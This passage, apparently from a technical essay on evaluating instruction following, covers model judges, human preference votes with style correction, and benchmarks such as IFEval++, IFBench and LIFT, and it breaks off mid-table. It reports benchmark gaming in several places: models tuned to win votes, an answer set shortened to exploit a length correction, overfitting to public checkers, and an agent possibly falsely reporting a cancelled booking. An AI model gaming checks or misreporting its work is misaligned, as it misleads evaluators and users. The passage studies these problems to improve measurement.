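GPT-4.1's gain of almost 12 points probably overstates the benefit of separate calls. GPT-4.1 was one of the judges whose separate, reasoned verdicts became the labels for the easy part, so when it checks those items the same way again, it largely repeats its earlier verdicts. It scored 95.72% on them with separate calls and 79.75% when it checked the whole list at once. On the hard part, which other models labelled, the scores were much closer, at 63.23% and 59.03%. Qwen2.5-32B had no role in the labelling and still gained 7.5 points, so separate calls very likely do help. However, every item was included because judges disagreed when they checked whole lists, and this selection also favours separate calls.

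In these experiments, asking the judge for reasons helped every time, whereas it had hurt GPT-4 on LLMBar. Both the models and the task were different. A judge that compares two whole answers can use its reasons to justify a general impression, while a judge that checks a single requirement has something definite to look for in the text.

The choice of judge can also change a benchmark score by more than models usually differ. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade the same answers to CFBench, a Chinese benchmark with lists of requirements. When each judge checked a whole list at once without giving reasons, the reported share of requirements met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges checked each requirement in a separate call and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the judges became more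 accurate, since they can make the same mistakes. But because all three graded the same answers, at least two of the original scores must have been wrong.

Some kinds of requirement were harder to judge than others, including some precise ones. On requirements about the order of items, such as a list that must run from oldest to newest, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 94.7%. Pan and colleagues also name format and assigned roles as common weaknesses. Code can often check format instead, but judges of role play need to be tested on items about roles.

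### The judge that always says yes

Most answers meet most of their requirements, so a judge can be right most of the time without detecting any failures. The data from MCJudgeBench, the test set behind the pond example, show how serious this is. Lee and colleagues published it in May 2026 with 653 requirements from 141 instructions. Human annotators decided that the answers met 555 of the requirements, failed 65 and partly met 33. A judge that says "yes" to everything would thus have an accuracy of

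555/653 = 0.850

Lee and colleagues tested seven models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of eleven configurations. Eight of the eleven scored below 0.850. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, judged about five more requirements correctly than a program that always answers "yes".

The researchers therefore also report macro-F1. For each of the three labels, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases with that label that the judge finds. Then

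F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 values, so the 33 partial cases count as much as the 555 successes. The always-yes judge has a precision of 0.850 and a recall of 1 on "yes", which gives an F1 of 0.919. It never finds a "no" or a "partial", so its F1 on both is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.919/3 = 0.306. All eleven configurations scored higher than that, from 0.441 to 0.637. Balanced accuracy would expose the constant judge too, since it would be exactly 50% with two labels and 33% with three.

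| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdicts that changed in five repeats | Verdicts that changed with the prompt's layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
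| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% |

Accuracy can be misleading. Qwen3.5-4B ranked third of the eleven on accuracy but third from last on macro-F1. It belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, which may have made it more lenient.

Rare failures also make a judge's rejections less reliable. Suppose a judge finds 80% of the 65 failures and wrongly rejects only 5% of the 555 met requirements. It then makes 52 correct rejections and about 28 false ones, so roughly a third of its rejections are wrong. A researcher who reads only the rejected answers to see how a model fails would spend a lot of time on answers that comply.

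The judges were weakest by far on partial compliance. Most of them marked a partly met requirement "yes" more often than "partial", even though their own prompt described the three labels and told them not to reward fluency or overall quality when an answer violates a requirement. An answer might, for example, give three reasons as requested but support only two of them with the required examples. Counting all 33 partial cases as full compliance would raise the share of requirements met from 85.0% to 90.0%. An error of that size could cause a benchmark that counts only fully met requirements to rank two models wrongly. However, 33 cases are too few to determine reliably which judge handles partial compliance best.

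Lee and colleagues then measured how stable the verdicts are. They ran each judge five times on the same input with random sampling and counted the requirements whose verdict changed at least once. In two separate tests with random sampling off, they changed the layout of the judge's prompt, for instance by reversing the order of the requirements, and reworded or rearranged the answers in ways people had confirmed didn't affect compliance. Rewording the answers changed between 3.6% and 7.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

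The figures for repeats look worse partly because a verdict has more chances to change across five runs than in a single comparison. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, two runs disagreed on 7.4% of requirements on average. Even so, if changes were independent, two runs on a list of eight requirements would differ in at least one verdict about 46% of the time (1 − 0.926⁸).

A judge's stability isn't evidence of its accuracy. The always-yes judge is perfectly stable because it gives the same answer whatever the correct verdict is. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most consistent judge over repeated runs, but turning reasoning on made it more accurate and far less consistent. When a new layout or wording changed whether a verdict was correct, it was roughly as likely to fix an error as to introduce one. Averaging several runs can reduce random variation in a score, but it won't remove a lenient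 judge's bias.

### Building a small judge test set

Published test sets show which judges to avoid, but a judge's accuracy depends on the kind of requirement and on the models that wrote the answers. The judges in these studies are also older than the newest models that a tester might use. A few hundred verdicts on a tester's own material are enough to find serious problems:

1. **Collect natural cases.** Take requirements from the benchmark that the judge will grade, and answers from the models under test. Include plenty of failures. Lee and colleagues used a small model to write their answers because stronger models produced too few.
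2. **Label them by hand.** Two people decide separately whether each answer meets the requirement and then discuss their disagreements. If they can't settle a case, the requirement is probably too vague and needs rewriting. Their initial rate of agreement shows roughly how well any judge could be expected to do.
3. **Add near misses.** For their pilot set, Pan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 change a compliant answer as little as possible so that it broke one requirement, and repair a non-compliant answer in the same way. People checked every edit. This turned 253 labelled cases into 506, half of them compliant.
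4. **Cross compliance with surface quality.** Write a polished and a plain version of each answer, and check that the new version hasn't changed the correct verdict. If the requirement is itself about tone or formatting, vary some other feature. An answer to a neighbouring instruction, as in LLMBar, is another good source of polished failures.
5. **Run the judge exactly as in the real evaluation.** Use the same prompt and settings, and the same number of requirements per call. Repeat some of the calls, and reverse the order of the requirements or of the two answers.
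6. **Report the pass rate in each of the four cells.** Balanced accuracy and the surface effect follow from these. The pass rates on compliant and non-compliant answers can also serve to correct the final score for the judge's errors.

Comparing the judge's accuracy on edited and natural failures is worthwhile because the edited ones may be easier to spot, or may carry traces of the model that edited them. A judge that catches the edited failures but misses the natural ones isn't ready for use.

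With 50 answers in each cell, a judge like judge A would have a standard error of about 5 points on the surface effect and 3 points on balanced accuracy. A surface effect of 25 points would be unmistakable. A difference of 4 points in accuracy between two judges could easily be due to chance, and confirming it would take several hundred answers per cell. These estimates assume that all the answers are independent, but polished and plain versions of the same answer are not.

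Anyone who uses the test set to improve the judge's prompt needs fresh items to measure the result, because the prompt may fit quirks of the answers used to develop it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops instructions for judges, set aside 100 cases from each part of RewardBench 2 for development and tested on the rest. That left only 60 prompts in the part on precise instruction following, where a score near 50% has a standard error of more than 6 points.

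## Using human votes and correcting them for style

People supply most of the verdicts in a judge test set, and some evaluations use human verdicts instead of a model judge. But people also notice how well an answer reads before they check it, and their verdicts measure different things depending on the question researchers ask them.

### Separate questions or a single vote

The labellers who worked for Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 filled in a form for each answer and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. Of the form's eleven yes-or-no questions, the two compliance questions mentioned earlier cover the task and the constraints separately. If the request is "Write a story about a wise frog in two paragraphs", a four-paragraph story about the frog attempts the right task but breaks the constraint, while two paragraphs on what frogs eat satisfy the constraint but miss the task.

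The ranking reflects more than compliance by design. Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers that, for most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful. In borderline cases, the labellers had to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. An answer that follows the instruction can therefore rank below one that doesn't. Another weakness is that the form asks for the overall rating first, so labellers have already formed a general opinion before they answer the questions on compliance.

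Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, asks users for much less than InstructGPT's form asked of labellers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the process. A user sends one prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the response they prefer, and the site then reveals the models' names. One advantage over InstructGPT's form is that the voter wrote the prompt and knows what it meant, while Ouyang and colleagues' labellers had to guess what other people wanted. But the vote doesn't record whether the winning response followed the instruction, or whether the voter checked.

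### How surface quality sways people

To test what people reward, Wu and Aji (2023, *Style Over Substance*) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, then checked and edited the answers by hand. One answer with major factual errors recommends relieving stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Crowd workers, experts with a master's degree and two model judges compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

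| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means they would prefer the wrong answer about 58% of the time. Experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, but their ratings are rough because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. People's preference for factual errors over bad grammar is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Crowd workers rated answers with factual errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones, and experts clearly preferred the ungrammatical answers. Only GPT-4 rated answers with factual errors well above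 ungrammatical ones.

The preference for longer answers also comes partly from the instructions, which included level of detail among the criteria. These results show that length can outweigh accuracy, but they don't show that it can outweigh compliance, because none of the questions asked for a particular length.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) come closer to measuring compliance in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had one group of crowd workers rate answers from 1 to 5 and a different group mark whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including failure to meet a formatting or length requirement in the prompt. Refusals lowered the overall ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered them much less.

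Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. They marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowd workers missed factual errors and misrepresentations in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. But assertiveness had no significant effect on how often they reported formatting errors or irrelevant content. It therefore seems to hide errors that take effort to check, such as a figure changed in a summary, more than it hides a missing list. The models were from 2023, and the study could have missed a small effect on formatting judgments.

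As a control, some pairs in the study included an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so people can evidently recognise an answer to an entirely different request. The workers also marked these answers as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the other judgments.

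### How often people agree

The rates cited earlier for how often two people choose the same answer, 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, aren't directly comparable. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) made annotators pick one of two answers, while MT-Bench annotators could also call a tie. Random choices on MT-Bench would therefore agree about 33% of the time, not 50% as stated earlier. Among votes that weren't ties, agreement on MT-Bench was 81%. The table corrects each figure for guessing with the same formula as before.

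| Dataset | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, two options | 66% | 50% | 0.32 |
| MT-Bench, with ties | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| MT-Bench, without ties | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |

The MT-Bench annotators were mostly graduate students. They compared models ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many pairs had an obvious winner. The higher agreement may be due more to these easy comparisons than to better judgment.

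Low agreement among voters matters less for ranking models than for judging a single answer, because thousands of votes average out random disagreement. But a preference that most voters share, such as a liking for long answers, doesn't average out however many people vote, so the operators of voting sites have tried to remove its effect statistically.

### Taking style out of the score

Most such corrections start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model m a strength β_m and assumes that

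P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. A regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale.

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z's are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ measures how much the corresponding feature helps an answer win. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined tokens, so a 20-token difference counts for much less between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (z ≈ 0.02) than between answers of 40 and 20 (z ≈ 0.33). The regression estimates the β's and γ's together, but the corrected ranking uses only the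 β's, which amounts to predicting the votes as if both answers had the same length and formatting.

In this invented example, length is the only feature. Model B's answer is three times as long as model A's in 800 votes, and B wins 65% of them. In another 200 votes, the answers are equally long, and B wins 45%.

1. Without the correction, B wins 610 of the 1,000 votes. The log odds are ln(0.61/0.39) ≈ 0.45, so B leads by 78 points.
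2. When the answers are equally long, z = 0, and β_B − β_A = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20.
3. When B's answer is three times as long, z = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The log odds are ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62, so −0.20 + 0.5γ = 0.62 and γ ≈ 1.64.
4. Setting z to 0 everywhere leaves −0.20, so B now trails by 35 points.

The calculation works only because the length difference varies. If B's answers were always three times as long as A's, the votes would determine only the sum (β_B − β_A) + 0.5γ, and any split of that sum between strength and style would fit the votes equally well. Chatbot Arena can still separate the two because it estimates one γ per feature from the votes on all models, which assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

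### What the correction did to the rankings

AlpacaEval introduced a similar correction a few months earlier, although its votes come from GPT-4 Turbo rather than people. The judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length could easily change the result. Prompting the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%, and prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

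They modelled the judge's preference as

σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·d )

where m is the model under test and b the baseline. The θ's are the strengths of the two models, Δ is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and d is the difficulty of the instruction, which may affect the models differently (the ψ terms). The tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the corrected win rate. For the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo, it was 41.9% and 51.6%, a much smaller spread.

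The rankings changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral that Snorkel had tuned on preferences wrote answers more than twice as long, and it fell 8 places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The models that lost the most places were mostly open models that their developers had tuned on preferences, which suggests that some of them had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

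The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The human votes behind Chatbot Arena had no style correction at that time, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias. It may only mean that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than people did, and the correction removed the excess.

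Each model in AlpacaEval has its own φ, which a developer can exploit. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the short answers' losses to their length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. A single γ for all models should be harder to manipulate this way, since one model contributes only a small share of the votes. Controlling for length also doesn't stop other kinds of cheating, such as the constant answer described earlier.

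On Chatbot Arena, correcting for style lowered GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Li and colleagues found that length had a much larger effect than any of the three formatting features. For most of the model judges that Soumik tested, formatting mattered more than length, so a correction estimated from human votes may not suit a model judge.

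### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for votes came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which ranked second overall. The score came from what Meta called an experimental chat version, which was different from the version people could download.

After users questioned the result, LMArena, as the site's operators then called themselves, published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. They said that style and tone had been an important factor in the votes, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to optimise for human preference. They also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked about 32nd.

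With style control, the experimental version had ranked fifth, so correcting for length and formatting removed only a small part of its advantage over the downloadable one. The gap between the two may not be due to style alone, because Meta may have changed more than that. Still, the operators' comment was about tone, which the four features didn't cover. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* notes that recent models had become more emotionally expressive, and adds the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive.

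The operators also changed their rules. The leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025) limits the ranking to generally available models. Since September 2025, the site has tagged any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. These rules ensure that people can use the ranked model, but they don't stop a developer from releasing a model tuned for votes.

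### Arena's practice in 2026

Arena has kept the method and extended it, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there than in chat. This implies that style control had become the default for chat.

In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from the 10% of ordinary single-model conversations that it had been turning into comparisons between two models. It found that people in these comparisons also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier messages. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. This approach can correct for a known bias with only one more variable, but somebody has to notice the bias first.

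For agents, Arena has moved partly away from votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, also records what users do, such as downloading a file, retrying or correcting the model. One of its measures, steerability, at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake straight after a user's correction. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Since September 2026, the measure has covered every turn that can be judged. Corrections are closer to a record of compliance than votes are, but users can only correct failures they notice, and they might well miss an agent's false report that a booking was cancelled.

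### When the user asked for the style

Some instructions require a particular length or format. In the invented example above, suppose the user asked for a detailed report in half of the 800 votes where B's answer was longer. Model A ignored the request and wrote a paragraph, so B won 85% of those votes. In the other half, users didn't ask for a long answer, and B won 45%, the same as when the answers were equally long. Length alone then had no effect, and B gained votes only by following instructions.

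B still wins (85% + 45%)/2 = 65% of the 800 votes, so every number in the calculation stays the same. The regression again gives γ ≈ 1.64 and puts B 35 points behind. The correction attributes B's entire advantage in compliance to style and removes it. A model that produces a table when the user asks for one can lose credit in the same way if the other model doesn't.

When the user asks for a short answer, the error is in the opposite direction. If A writes the one sentence requested and beats B's three paragraphs, the positive γ implies that A won despite being shorter, so A gets too much credit for complying.

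How much this distorts real rankings depends on how often prompts specify length or layout and how often models differ in meeting those requests. The votes Arena added in May 2026 include more instruction-following prompts than earlier votes, so the problem may have grown.

Length can also go with quality for other reasons. On a reasoning question, for example, Li and colleagues note that working through the steps may make an answer both longer and better. They describe their analysis as observational and propose randomised trials. Each voter would see either a long or a short version of the same answer, chosen at random, so any difference in votes would come from the length. Both versions would have to follow the instructions equally well, which code can confirm for verifiable requirements.

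A tester who has only the votes can reduce the problem by estimating the γ's from prompts that don't specify length or formatting. For votes on the remaining prompts, the tester needs a different comparison, such as whether each answer stayed within the requested length.

### A corrected preference is still a preference

Even if the style correction worked perfectly, each β would still combine compliance with accuracy, insight and everything else that voters value in the substance of a model's answers. Two models could have the same β when one follows instructions more reliably and the other knows more.

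The scores also have no fixed zero. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so adding the same number to every β leaves all the predicted votes unchanged:

(β_A + k) − (β_B + k) = β_A − β_B

The ranking could stay the same even if every model on the site began to ignore word limits equally often. No value of β means that a model follows 80% of its instructions, and a 50-point lead doesn't show whether either model follows most of them.

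A tester who uses human raters to measure compliance therefore has to ask them about compliance. Separate questions aren't always enough. Wu and Aji had crowd workers rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and found no significant improvement over a single overall judgment. But those qualities are broad, and judging accuracy requires knowledge or research. A crowd worker can check whether an answer has the requested five sections by looking at it. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that an assertive tone in the answer has little influence on such checks, though their results for misrepresented source material are less encouraging.

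A form could combine these designs by having one group answer a yes-or-no question for each requirement, as InstructGPT's labellers did for constraints in general, and a different group vote on which answer they prefer. If the same people did both, the order of the form could let their overall preference influence their compliance verdicts. The tester would also mix in polished answers known to fail the requirements and plain answers known to meet them, as in a judge test set, because style can sway human graders too. Voters on a public site could also say whether each response did what they asked, since only they know for certain what that was.

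## Checking that the score carries over to new wordings and new requirements

A benchmark can grade every answer correctly and still overstate how well a model follows instructions, because the model may have been trained on the same kinds of requirement. This could easily happen with IFEval, since its 25 types of requirement and the code that checks them are public. GPT-4 passed 76.9% of its prompts in 2023, and GPT-5 passed 95.9% of a slightly corrected version in 2025. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports scores above 80% even for models with 2 billion parameters, and says that developers usually improve this skill by generating training data for it. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, combined synthetic requests with IFEval's types of requirement.

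The best models score so high on IFEval that it can hardly separate them, and it can't show whether they would do as well on requirements they weren't trained on. Testers can check by changing first the wording of the prompts and then the requirements.

### Ten versions of each prompt

IFEval++, a benchmark introduced in December 2025 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, keeps IFEval's 541 prompts and adds nine related ones to each. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. The additions are of three kinds, with three prompts of each:

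- **Rewordings** ask for the same thing in other words, such as "a blog-style article" of at least 400 words.
- **Extra requirements** add a demand that doesn't conflict with the original one, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The score still depends only on the original requirement.
- **Changed requirements** alter the demand itself, for instance to "around 450 words". If there is nothing to adjust, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

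A language model wrote the new prompts, and GPT-5-mini screened them using the checkers' code as a reference. In a test, GPT-5-mini caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, though accidental flaws may be harder to spot.

The benchmark's measure, reliable@k, scores a group of k related prompts 1 if the model passes all of them and 0 otherwise, and averages these scores over the groups. In an invented example, two models each pass 36 of 40 prompts, which are split into ten groups of four. Model A's four failures are all in one group, so its reliable@4 is 90%. Model B's failures are in four different groups, so its reliable@4 is 60%. Both models have 90% accuracy, but small changes to a request more often change whether model B passes.

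The researchers tested 46 models. The table shows the percentage of groups that three of them passed, where every group includes the original prompt.

| Model | Original only | With three rewordings | With three extra requirements | With three changed requirements | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
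| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 61.8%. The largest is Qwen3-0.6B's, measured relative to its original score, and equals about 36 percentage points. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, 18.3%. Some rankings also change. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

### Misunderstanding, harder prompts or chance

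The drops are less alarming than they look, because reliable@10 requires passing all ten prompts, including the original, so it can never be higher than accuracy on the original prompts. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures tend to occur in the same groups of prompts.

Chance explains part of the drop. The researchers ran the original prompts ten times on four models, with random sampling, and counted how often all ten runs passed. By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 92.1% to 85.6%, a drop of 6.5 points with no change to the prompts, compared with 21.1 points on the related prompts. For Qwen3-8B, the drops were 16.6 and 28.8 points. The comparison is rough because the models answered the related prompts without random sampling.

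Rewording seems to matter little for strong models. Llama passed the original prompt and three rewordings 88.9% of the time. Interpolating between its results for one run and for ten suggests that it would pass four runs of the same prompt at most 90% of the time, so rewording seems to add few failures beyond the normal variation between runs. GPT-5 passed both the original and one rewording 93.3% of the time. Its accuracy on the rewording was therefore at least 93.3%, which is at most 2.6 points below its accuracy on the original, so it can't have relied much on memorised wording. Qwen3-0.6B passed both only 47.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the original alone, so wording may be a problem for such small models.

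Extra and changed requirements lowered the scores more, and many of these prompts are harder. "Around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400 words", and Qwen3-8B had particular trouble with "around" in a separate experiment on word counts. The type of requirement also matters. On average, six fairly strong models passed 96.0% of the groups that required a title, but only 38.7% of those that required all capitals.

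Faulty prompts may cause some of the failures, because a model can't pass a group that contains even one. If a random 1% of the new prompts were faulty, about 9% of the groups would contain at least one. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 all passed the same share of the JSON groups, 52.9%. They may share a weakness, or some of the prompts may be faulty. It would help to check whether all three failed on the same prompts and whether those prompts are sound.

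For strong models, the drops in score seem to come mostly from harder prompts and chance. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester should use only rewordings and run the original prompt equally often for comparison.

IFEval++ tests the same 25 types of requirement as IFEval, so it can't detect whether a model has practiced those types. The researchers showed this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other variants of IFEval's prompts, removing only exact copies of the test prompts. The model's reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to above 45% within 200 training steps, while training on general instruction data slightly lowered it.

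### New types of requirement

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test models on types of requirement they were unlikely to have practised. It has 58 new types, some suggested by people who use language models and others written to test basic skills such as counting and copying. One is to write twice as many declarative sentences as questions, and another is to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). Code checks whether responses meet the requirements. The researchers made 300 prompts by adding one or two requirements to real user requests, and people checked that each requirement suited its request.

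When IFBench came out in 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's instruction types, meaning that they learned those types but not how to handle new ones.

The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately included difficult requirements in IFBench, and a model with no practice on either benchmark would probably also do worse on it. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained an earlier version of Tülu on 29 further types of requirement, plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. Including all of IFEval's types gave the best IFEval score, but the number included affected IFBench scores much less. In another experiment, they changed the numbers in the requirements, so a model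 might practise limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then face limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on different numbers from those in the test consistently scored lower than models trained on the same numbers, so practice didn't fully carry over even within a single type.

Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot, but not for every developer. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% on the same leaderboard and that three leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability at the time, so general ability doesn't explain the difference.

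The best IFBench score is still about 13 points below GPT-5's score on IFEval. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the gap has narrowed without closing. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says in Ai2's post that this kind of instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding or tool use. If he is right, the highest scores probably come from training aimed at instruction following. Some of that training may have used IFBench's requirement types and checkers, which have been public since 2025. A score of 83% on IFBench may therefore now overstate general ability, as IFEval's scores did.

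### Requirements for one part of an answer

Training can also fit a model to the form of a test's requirements. In IFEval and IFBench, a requirement usually applies to the whole answer, but a person might want only one section in German or a table in one particular place. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark of requests that apply to part of an answer.

LIFT-Bench has 784 tasks, and most ask for a document that follows a given outline. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German, trace the tournament's origins and contain the word "tournament" at least three times, while the other sections have their own requirements. Code or a model judge checks each requirement against its own section, so a German paragraph elsewhere wouldn't count. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score,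 and meeting the other requirements counts for 90%. Many of these requirements concern content, so the right format alone isn't enough for a high score. For comparison, some tasks have no outline and apply every requirement to the whole answer.

Of the 17 models tested, GPT-5.5 did best on the tasks with sections, averaging 0.96 out of 1, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.95. But when the requirements applied to the whole answer, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.71 and Kimi K3 scored 0.84. The whole-answer tasks were harder for all but one model, even when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten or fewer requirements. Perhaps requirements are harder to follow over a longer text.

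But that can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 nano, a small model that averaged 0.59 on the tasks with sections, matched GPT-5.5 on the whole-answer tasks and beat the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 also did about as well as GPT-5.5 on those tasks, although earlier Claude models were far behind GPT-5.5 on IFBench. So a model's rank can depend on the form of the test, even among tests that all measure instruction following.

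The judge's errors make the highest LIFT scores less reliable. Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 items. It rejected only 6 of the 227 compliant passages but accepted 45 of the 78 non-compliant ones. An average of 0.96 could therefore hide quite a few missed content requirements. Showing the judge only the relevant passage did help, since it accepted 68 of the 78 when it saw the whole document.

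### Private and newly generated prompts

Keeping a benchmark's prompts private prevents developers from training on them. Pyatkin and colleagues came close to this by taking IFBench's user requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, so a model trained on the public part wouldn't have seen them. Publishing IFBench ended this protection. Artificial Analysis runs private tests of other skills, such as 132 coding tasks in FrontierCode, but its instruction-following leaderboard uses the public IFBench.

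Keeping a test set private has drawbacks. Feedback from outside users helped reveal faulty prompts in IFEval, but nobody outside the project can find such faults in a private set. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the prompts to its developer. A private set made up of well-known types of requirement has the same weakness as IFEval++, because a model can be trained on those types using other prompts.

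LIFT's task generator is public, so anyone can make tasks about new topics. Memorising old prompts doesn't help a model with these tasks, but they have the same form and the same types of requirement unless somebody adds others.

A tester could combine the two approaches by publishing half of the requirement types, with their checkers, and keeping the other half private. Models released before publication can't have been trained for the public half of this test, so their scores show whether the halves are equally hard. If these older models pass about 60% of the prompts in each half, and a later model passes 90% of the public half and 70% of the private one, the 20-point difference between the later model's scores would probably come from training on the public requirement types. Its 10-point gain over the older models on the private half would be better evidence of general improvement.

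### When training rewards only the checks

Checkers can provide the reward in training as well as the score in a test. In the main experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues, a model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, code checked the requirements, and reinforcement learning made answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The training requirements came from IFEval's types and the 29 further types, none of which appear in IFBench. The reward did not depend on whether the answer dealt with the user's request.

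The table shows the results, including those for a mixed reward that the researchers tried afterwards. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates against a baseline model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
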